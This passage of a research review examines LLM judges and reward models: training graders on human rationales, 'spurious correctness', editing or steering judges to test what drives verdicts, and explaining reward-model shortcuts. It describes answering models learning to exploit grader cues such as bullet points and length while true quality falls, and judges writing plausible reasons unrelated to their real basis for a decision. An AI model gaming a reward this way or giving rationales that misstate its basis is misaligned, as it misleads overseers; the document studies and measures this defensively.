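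The measure does not subtract points for false reasons and gives no credit for sound reasons that no annotator mentioned. A judge that gives five reasons can score at most 0.71 against a list of seven. A low score therefore does not always mean that the reasons are bad, but these limits apply equally to o3 and o3-mini.

### Training on verdicts and reasons

Wang and colleagues then used human reasons to train generative reward models, which write reasons before giving a verdict. The reward for each response is

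(score for the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

The score for the reasons also depends on their order. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The first match adds 1, because the judge's first reason matches, and the second adds 2/3, because two of its first three reasons match. Dividing the sum by the annotators' four reasons gives a score of (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the same two matches came fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

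| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that cite concrete evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone taught the model to choose the right answer but made its reasons worse. That reward gave a careful reason no more credit than "B is more detailed". Rewarding the reasons as well improved both the reasons and the verdicts. For the larger of the two models, accuracy rose from 75.7 to 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, and from 84.9 to 87.1 percent on RM-Bench, which includes stylistic distractions.

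### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a yes-or-no test to a grader's reasons. Each pair of answers has a reference judgment that explains why one is better. A checking model extracts the decisive points from that judgment and checks whether the grader's reasons contain them. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail this test.

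In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. Answer A is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while answer B talks about the amygdala. The grader prefers A because of the bullet points, but the reference judgment in favor of A is based on its empathy. The grader's verdict is correct, so an ordinary benchmark would count it as a success.

On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 11.7 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 37.9 percent for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 59.0 percent for RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, although the three models' verdict accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the verdict lowers spurious correctness. It did for most of the models they tested both with and without reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate with reasoning on all three benchmarks.

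Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, between 1.6 and 5.6 percent, but it had also written the reference judgments and checked the matches. For HelpSteer3, it based the references on reviews by human annotators. For the other two benchmarks, it had only the winning answer and inferred the reasons, so agreement with those references means agreement with Gemini's explanation of a human choice. In a check of 53 cases from HelpSteer3, people and Gemini largely agreed on whether two sets of reasons matched (F1 of 0.90), but the check did not test the references that Gemini wrote from labels alone.

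Their training method, R-Align, adds a reference judgment to every training pair and gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the reasons match. Otherwise the reward is 0. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the results on HelpSteer3 were:

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
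| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on verdicts barely changed the rate (from 45.8 to 44.6 percent), so this kind of training doesn't always make the reasons worse. R-Align lowered the rate to 34.6 percent.

### Do better reasons mean a better basis for the decision?

Both studies measure agreement with reasons that people or Gemini approved of, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction. In the presentation example, a grader that decides because of the bullet points but has learned to write about empathy gets the same full reward as one that decides because of empathy. The reward depends only on the text of the reasons and the verdict, which are the same in both cases.

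A spurious reason in a rationale also doesn't prove that the grader relied on it. The rationale may mention bullet points even though the answer's kindness determined the verdict. "Spurious correctness" therefore describes only the stated reasons. Only a counterfactual edit, such as removing the bullet points, could show whether they affected the verdict.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that reasons and verdicts can improve separately. They added the rewards for reasons and verdicts instead of multiplying them, with a weight of 0.8 on the reasons. Average accuracy on the two benchmarks was slightly higher, at 85.5 percent compared with 84.6, but the model's reasons contradicted its own verdict in 16.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent when the rewards were multiplied. They conclude that multiplication is essential for linking reasons to verdicts. Multiplication did make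 open contradictions rarer, but a judge could still pick an answer because of a cue and then write approved reasons for it without contradicting itself.

There is still some reason to expect this training to change the decision. To state that an advertisement exceeds its limit, a judge has to detect that it does. Once the judge has written this down, it can use the information when it writes the verdict, and doing so is an easy way to be correct more often.

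### What the answering models learned

If a grader relies on a spurious cue, an answering model trained with that grader should learn to produce the cue, and the model's real performance should suffer. Both teams therefore trained answering models with their graders.

Wang and colleagues compared two answering models on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests and creative writing tasks. On creative writing, the model whose grader had trained on reasons scored 69.1 percent and the other scored 62.0. On the difficult requests, they scored 21.2 and 19.1 percent respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals. These scores come from an LLM judge, which could share a weakness with the graders.

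Lai and colleagues used a wider range of tests. They used each grader to train an 8-billion-parameter answering model. With the 14-billion-parameter graders, the answering model averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks when the grader was trained with R-Align, and 59.4 when it was trained on verdicts alone. The average gain was 1.2 points on the five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science, code and checkable instructions, and 4.3 points on the three that cover conversation and general requests. The gains on mathematics and science are better evidence, because an answering model can't get a correct result by adding bullet points. But these gains are small, and the score for code fell by 0.7 points.

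In an earlier comparison, RRM-32B and an untrained Qwen3-14B chose the correct answer about equally often, but RRM-32B had much more spurious correctness. When each grader was used to train an answering model, both answering models earned rising rewards. The one trained with Qwen3-14B improved on the benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Across seven graders, the answering model's performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of verdicts that had both the right answer and the right reasons, and at 0.37 with the share that had the right answer, regardless of reasons.

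Seven graders are too few to be confident of this difference. Treating them as independent gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about 0.68 to 0.99 and about −0.53 to 0.88, but they are not independent, because six of them are Qwen3 models or were trained from one.

These results suggest that training on reasons produces a better grader, but they do not show why. A list of specific faults contains much more information than the name of the preferred answer, so the grader may simply have learned more about quality. In R-Align, the grader also learned from judgments written by Gemini, a stronger model. The answering models were also penalised during training for answers much longer than a reference answer, so the results do not show whether R-Align's grader would have resisted favouring long answers without that penalty.

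### Editing the reasons

A direct test would change the judge's reasons and see whether the verdict changes to match. The experimenter lets the judge write its reasons, stops it before the verdict, replaces the reasons with ones that favour the other answer, and lets it continue with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The new reasons must not state a conclusion such as "so B is better", because the judge could copy it.

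If the verdict stays the same, the judge was not deciding from its reasons. If it changes, the reasons had an influence, but a cue may still have shaped them. Separating the two requires changing the labels and the reasons independently, as Zaman and Srivastava did with hints. Here are invented probabilities that a judge chooses answer A:

| | Reasons written when A was "expert" | Reasons written when B was "expert" |
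|---|---|---|
| A now has the "expert" label | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| B now has the "expert" label | 0.70 | 0.25 |

A judge can decide mostly from its reasons and still be strongly biased by the label. Changing only the label moves this judge's probability by 0.10, while changing only the reasons moves it by 0.45. In normal use, changing the label also changes the reasons, so the probability moves by 0.55, and most of that bias passes through the reasons. Proof-before-preference could fail in the same way if the labels influenced the notes.

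Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues reports such a test. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) provides a template for one, with seven edits to the written reasoning of language models. Some preserve the content, such as a paraphrase of the whole chain, while others add a faulty step or insert the beginning of an unrelated argument. The paraphrase would be a useful control for a judge. If it changed the verdict as often as opposing reasons did, the judge would be reacting to the edit itself rather than to the content.

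*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) intervenes on the activations of 41 judges rather than on their reasons. It runs each judge with the two answers swapped, inserts the internal state from the point of decision into the original run, and checks whether the verdict changes. For 39 of the judges, the verdict changed on most of the tested pairs at one or more depths in the network. The experiment shows where in the network the verdict forms, but it cannot separate the influence of the reasons from that of the answers, because the inserted state may reflect both.

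The test in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) is closer to what is needed, although it concerns fact-checking. It uses a masked diffusion model, which can fill gaps in a text in any order. The researchers first held a wrong verdict in place and had the model write the justification. In 44 percent of cases, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the correct one. They then held the corrupted justifications in place and had the model fill in only the verdict, after taking steps to keep the justifications from revealing it. The verdict depended strongly on the quality of the justification.

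The same model usually settled on a verdict within its first few steps and wrote the justification afterwards, so a model can decide early and still be influenced by its reasons. It is less clear whether this also holds for LLM judges, because most of them write from left to right and compare two answers instead of checking one claim.

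## How can an explanation be tested against the grader it describes?

Most reward models output only a score, so there is no written rationale to edit. Someone has to propose an explanation, such as "this reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step solutions", and check it against the scores. If the explanation is right, adding steps to an answer should raise its score and removing them should lower it.

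*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this check part of the training of a language model that explains reward models. In one example, the task was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 points to an answer that reached v = 24 in two numbered steps, and 2.4 points to an answer that only stated v = 4 with 95 percent confidence. Both are wrong, since v is −1. The explainer's hypothesis was that step-by-step explanations raise the score. Adding one to the lower-scored answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing it from the higher-scored answer lowered that score by 3.6. Another hypothesis, that restating the equation raises the score, also passed the check (+0.7 and −0.5), although repeating the question does not make an answer better.

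### Adding and removing the proposed feature

The explainer learns in two stages, while the reward model stays fixed:

1. GPT-4o proposes features for 4,825 pairs of answers that the reward model has scored. A smaller model, such as Qwen3-4B, learns to produce similar proposals.
2. The smaller model proposes features for 4,000 pairs, with four attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini adds every feature to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores the rewrites. Features that pass both edits become examples of good output, and an equal number of the others become examples of bad output. The explainer then trains on this preference data.

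He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three features per pair and a different model as the rewriter. The table gives two percentages. The first is the share of features that passed both edits. The second is the accuracy of preference prediction, in which another model receives one feature and both answers, and picks the answer that fits the feature better. The prediction is correct if that answer also has the higher score.

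| Reward model and measure | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B after supervised training | Qwen3-4B after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3: both edits | 35.57 | 32.33 | 48.44 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3: preference prediction | 74.56 | 73.56 | 91.56 |
| Skywork-V2: both edits | 35.00 | 27.14 | 41.43 |
| Skywork-V2: preference prediction | 79.22 | 60.78 | 86.19 |
| RM-Mistral: both edits | 38.11 | 37.96 | 42.86 |
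| RM-Mistral: preference prediction | 76.89 | 78.47 | 86.84 |

Explainers trained to copy GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o, but they outperformed it after further training on the reward model's feedback. An explainer with 8 billion parameters reached 45.32 percent on RM-Mistral, and the best-trained explainers stayed below 50 percent for all three reward models. An older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed both edits only 19 to 23 percent of the time.

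The high figures for preference prediction are weaker evidence about the grader. If the higher-scored answer is both correct and more detailed, "gives more detail" predicts the preference even when the reward model ignored the detail. For FsfairX, at least 43 percent (91.56 − 48.44) of the best explainer's features must have described the pair correctly but failed an edit.

### What a failed edit means

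A feature can fail an edit test even when the explanation that names it is correct. Suppose a grader gives full credit for organisation if an answer has either headings or numbered steps. Removing the headings from an answer that has both leaves the score unchanged, and so does adding headings to an answer that already has steps, because the steps alone earn full credit. Headings therefore fail both tests, although the grader would reward them in an answer without steps.

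An explanation may also name the right feature but get the direction of its effect wrong. In a study of how cues change a judge's activations, Xu and colleagues found that the sentence "92% of reviewers found this helpful" lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on all nine benchmarks, by 0.18 to 0.78 points on a ten-point scale. Someone guessing from the sentence's meaning would have predicted a rise.

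A rewrite may change more than the feature being tested, and the other change could affect the score. When a question asked what people use for entertainment, the lower-scored answer was "FM system". The rewriter was supposed to add the source of the information, and produced "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rose from −1.8 to −0.6, but the rewrite had also made the noun plural, as the question required. Another question asked why cattle can fly, and a muddled answer said that they have wings but do not fly naturally. To make the answer more direct, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front. The score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, perhaps because the answer was more direct, or because it now opened with a clear and correct statement.

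Two language models rated the quality of such rewrites above 9 out of 10 on average, but one of them had written the rewrites. The ratings also don't show whether a small side effect of the rewriting changed the grader's score.

Some wrong explanations will also pass, because He and colleagues count any rise or fall in the score as a success, however small. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, a wrong explanation would pass each of the two edits half the time and both a quarter of the time. The rate could be lower, because the rewriter may skip an edit that it cannot make locally, or higher if the rewrites have systematic side effects. The researchers made random edits to compare the quality of the rewrites but did not report how those edits affected the scores, so it is hard to say how much better than chance 48 percent is.

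### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for side effects that a rewriter introduces every time. They compare the first rewrite with a second one that restores the feature, rather than with the original.

To test the correction, they planted typos in film reviews that start with a vowel, then measured whether starting with a vowel affects the score. It shouldn't. FsfairX-LLaMA3 gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant and, without being asked, fixed the typos. The score rose to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote this version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The two ways of calculating the effect of the vowel give

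single rewrite: r(original) − r(rewrite) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

double rewrite: r(second rewrite) − r(rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

In the first result, the effect of the typos is mistaken for an effect of the vowel. In the second, both texts are free of typos, so only the vowel differs. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

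Reber and colleagues prove that the average over many texts is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the feature. Typo correction satisfies the first assumption if GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it rewrites. Length may violate it, because a rewriter may add facts when asked for a longer answer and delete them when asked for a shorter one. The double-rewrite estimate of length's effect would then include the value of those facts. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in their study of five cues, so their results also depend on these assumptions.

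The correction can change conclusions about a real reward model. A simple comparison of long and short answers gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from such simple comparisons. They also tested a reward model that the company NCSOFT had designed to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, length bias had fallen less than the simple comparison indicated, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

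He and colleagues cite this correction, but their own test compares each rewrite with the original. An invented example shows how a correct explanation can then fail. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, a feature contributes 0.3 of this, and any rewrite adds 0.5 by polishing the wording. Removing the feature gives

2.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.2

The score has risen, so the explanation fails. Restoring the feature in a second rewrite gives 2.5, and the difference between 2.5 and 2.2 is the correct 0.3. Requiring both edits to pass does protect against the opposite mistake of accepting a worthless feature. The edit that adds such a feature would pass because the polish raises the score, but the edit that removes it would fail because the polish raises that score too.

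### Does the training favour features that are easy to edit?

Preference training rewards the explainer for proposing features that pass both edits, so it discourages features that the rewriter cannot change. The instructions for adding a feature forbid the rewriter to fix mistakes or add facts or reasoning, so it cannot make a wrong answer correct without breaking these rules. If a reward model prefers an answer because it is correct, "Gives the correct answer" is therefore likely to become an example of bad output, and training makes the explainer less likely to propose it. "Uses bullet points" is much more likely to pass because the rewriter can add bullets with only a few extra characters.

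He and colleagues list 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral, including visible structure, friendly phrasing, closing summaries and caution about risks. Correctness is not on the list, although RM-Mistral chooses correctly in 63.5 percent of JudgeBench comparisons, where guessing would give 50. This fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers had filtered out task-specific features, and the reward model may respond to signs of correctness rather than to correctness itself. One could check by giving the explainer pairs of answers that differ only in correctness and counting how often it mentions this difference before and after preference training.

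### From explanations to debiasing data

He and colleagues also used the explanations to correct the reward models. They looked for features that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. For RM-Mistral, this produced six suspected shortcuts:

- padding
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating details that the user had given
- broadening the answer beyond the question
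- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

GPT-4o then wrote these features into the rejected answers of other preference pairs, and a second call checked that the chosen answer was still better. Crome also trains on edited answers, but its edits are based on a language model's assessment of quality, while the edits here target features the particular reward model had rewarded. Each reward model trained on 528 to 811 edited pairs and as many ordinary ones, and a control version trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

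| Reward model and benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX: RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| FsfairX: JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| FsfairX: JudgeBench | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral: RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| RM-Mistral: JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| RM-Mistral: JudgeBench | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
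| Skywork-V2: RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| Skywork-V2: JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |
| Skywork-V2: JudgeBench | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

RewardHackBench tests whether a reward model gives high scores to superficial or manipulative answers, and JudgeBench is used here to check general ability. On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone account for more than half of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. The edited pairs help most clearly on JudgeBiasBench, where they add 5.3 points over the control for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral. For Skywork, they add less than half a point on either bias benchmark, and the JudgeBench score is 1.2 points below the control.

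The comparison does not show that the explainer was necessary, because it had no control trained on a standard list of cues. The explainer may not have discovered the shortcuts unaided. The prompt that produced its first training examples listed unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts. About a fifth of its training data also came from two collections of known reward-model weaknesses.

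### Cues in the labels, with no grader to test

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) first searches a labelled dataset for cues, then tests whether a model uses them. A language model proposes surface patterns as small pieces of code, such as a check for more than a certain number of list items. *UNMASK* runs each check on the whole dataset and keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of it. If there is a model to test, another language model edits the pattern out of real examples, and the researchers measure how much the tested model's prediction changes.

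They tried this on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. Edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six, although both had trained on the same labels. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but the edits did not confirm that either classifier relied on it.

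Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the search to RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, without testing a reward model. In the safety subset, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which multiplied the odds of its label by 161. In the Focus subset, length and formatting were more common in rejected answers. They found no patterns in the subset on following precise instructions.

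These facts describe the benchmark's labels, not what any reward model relies on. A reward model may favour long answers and therefore do badly on Focus, or it may have learned from similar labels to avoid them. The labels also can't establish whether a pattern is spurious, since refusing a dangerous request, for example, is often the right response.

Their results on sentiment are another reason for caution about failed edits. On two sets of film reviews, removing words that predicted the rating had no significant effect on BERT in any of the 13 cases they could test. The edits had to preserve the sentiment of the review, so other words presumably still expressed it. The result is therefore better evidence that BERT did not depend on those particular words when the rest of the review made the same point than that it ignores sentiment words altogether.

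### Turning explanations into rules

A test on one answer reveals little about how a judge behaves in general. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) combines many local explanations into rules that predict the judge's verdict on new texts.

The first algorithm, CLoVE, explains single verdicts. In one example, a judge labels the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" harmful. A language model proposes reasons for both possible verdicts, and the word-ranking method LIME finds the words that influenced the judge's verdict. Another language model then discards every reason that those words do not support. The remaining explanation is that the question is harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

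The second algorithm, GloVE, merges these explanations. It groups similar reasons and has a language model suggest several labels for each group. A separate program estimates which label follows from the most reasons in the group, and that label replaces the reasons it covers. After several rounds, GloVE produces rules of the form "harmful IF a, DESPITE b or c". This rule predicts that the judge will call a text harmful if it contains a and at least one of the opposing reasons, b or c, and the prediction can be checked against the judge's actual verdict.

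Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on two judges that detect harmful content, using seven datasets. The rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71 to 98 percent of the texts, and with LlamaGuard on 57 to 97 percent. Some of the highest figures are weaker evidence because datasets such as HarmBench consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that calls everything harmful would almost always agree with a judge that flags nearly all of them. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 74 percent of the texts and with LlamaGuard on 60 percent.

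A method that builds a decision tree from single words had higher accuracy than GloVE for LlamaGuard on five of the seven datasets. But its F1 on XSTest was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, so it missed nearly all cases of one of the two verdicts. For Granite Guardian, GloVE matched or beat the decision tree on every dataset.

The rules also failed to reproduce a weakness of the judge. When the researchers surrounded texts from one dataset with unrelated content, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the rules rose by 4. Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness, which would be useful if the rules were meant to replace the judge. But rules meant to explain the judge should make the same mistakes as the judge. A reader of these rules would not learn that irrelevant text can change the verdict.

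People did not find the rules easy to use. In a test with 18 participants, those given GloVE's rules predicted the judge's verdict correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those given the word-based rules. The algorithm never adds or removes a reason in a text to see whether the verdict changes. Only LIME's word deletions connect a reason with the judge's behaviour, and the step from words to reasons depends on a language model's assessment.

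### Steering a judge without changing the text

Rewriting a text to change one feature always risks changing others. Xu and colleagues avoided this in their steering experiments by shifting the judge's activations along the direction for each cue instead of editing the text. They also compared these shifts with random shifts of the same size, a kind of baseline that the text edits in *RewardExplainer* lack.

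They also swapped the directions, for example by using one cue's direction where another's belonged. The wrong direction had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the right one, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The cues therefore seem to affect the score partly through the same mechanism. A text edit can show that a judge penalises both "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful" and a remark about the author's social group, but not whether it processes them in similar ways.

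The directions still come from pairs of texts, so they can also capture unintended differences between those texts. This risk is small for cues that consist of an added label or sentence, since the answer itself stays identical, but larger for length, where a language model rewrote the answer. Xu and colleagues also point out that their experiment shows only that the direction is sufficient to change the score. An unmodified judge may reach the same biased score through a different mechanism.

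### Do rubric criteria have separate controls?

Essay graders often give separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. Editing an essay can confirm that grammatical mistakes lower the score, but not whether the grader assesses grammar separately or forms a general impression that any kind of mistake makes worse. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) used steering to test this in *Inside the Scorer*.

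The study covered 25 open models with up to 10 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. The responses came from an English test for college students in Taiwan. A language model damaged good responses on one criterion at a time. For example, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" for grammar and "Three tuors will be given" for spelling. Two trained raters checked all 104 damaged responses and named the intended criterion every time. The average difference in activations between the good and damaged versions gave a direction for each criterion.

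For the two longer tasks, a simple probe could predict human scores from the activations, in which the criteria had partly separate directions. If the models used the criteria separately, the grammar direction should have helped an essay with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction did.

Adding the direction that matched a criterion raised the model's expected score barely more than adding a mismatched one. Averaged over all comparisons, the difference was only 0.0074 points, or 1.74 percent of the matching direction's effect. For five of the six criteria, the matching direction raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, on scales of up to five or six points. For the sixth, the relevance of the argument, it had no detectable effect.

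To check whether the directions were too similar to tell apart, Huang and colleagues removed the overlap between each pair and repeated the test. What was left still raised the score, but the matching direction again had no reliable advantage. Specificity was higher in the most reliably measured quarter of the directions, at 8.3 percent of the effect, so noise may hide some of it.

The shared control may arise because the models merge criteria that human raters keep apart, or because they reproduce a habit of human raters, whose overall impression of an essay tends to influence their marks on each criterion. The dataset contains only overall human scores, so the experiment cannot distinguish these two explanations.

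The models were also poor graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores. Among the seven best, which had correlations of at least 0.6, the advantage of the matching direction was still only 1.9 percent. Huang and colleagues did not test graders with instruction tuning or training on essays, which may behave differently.
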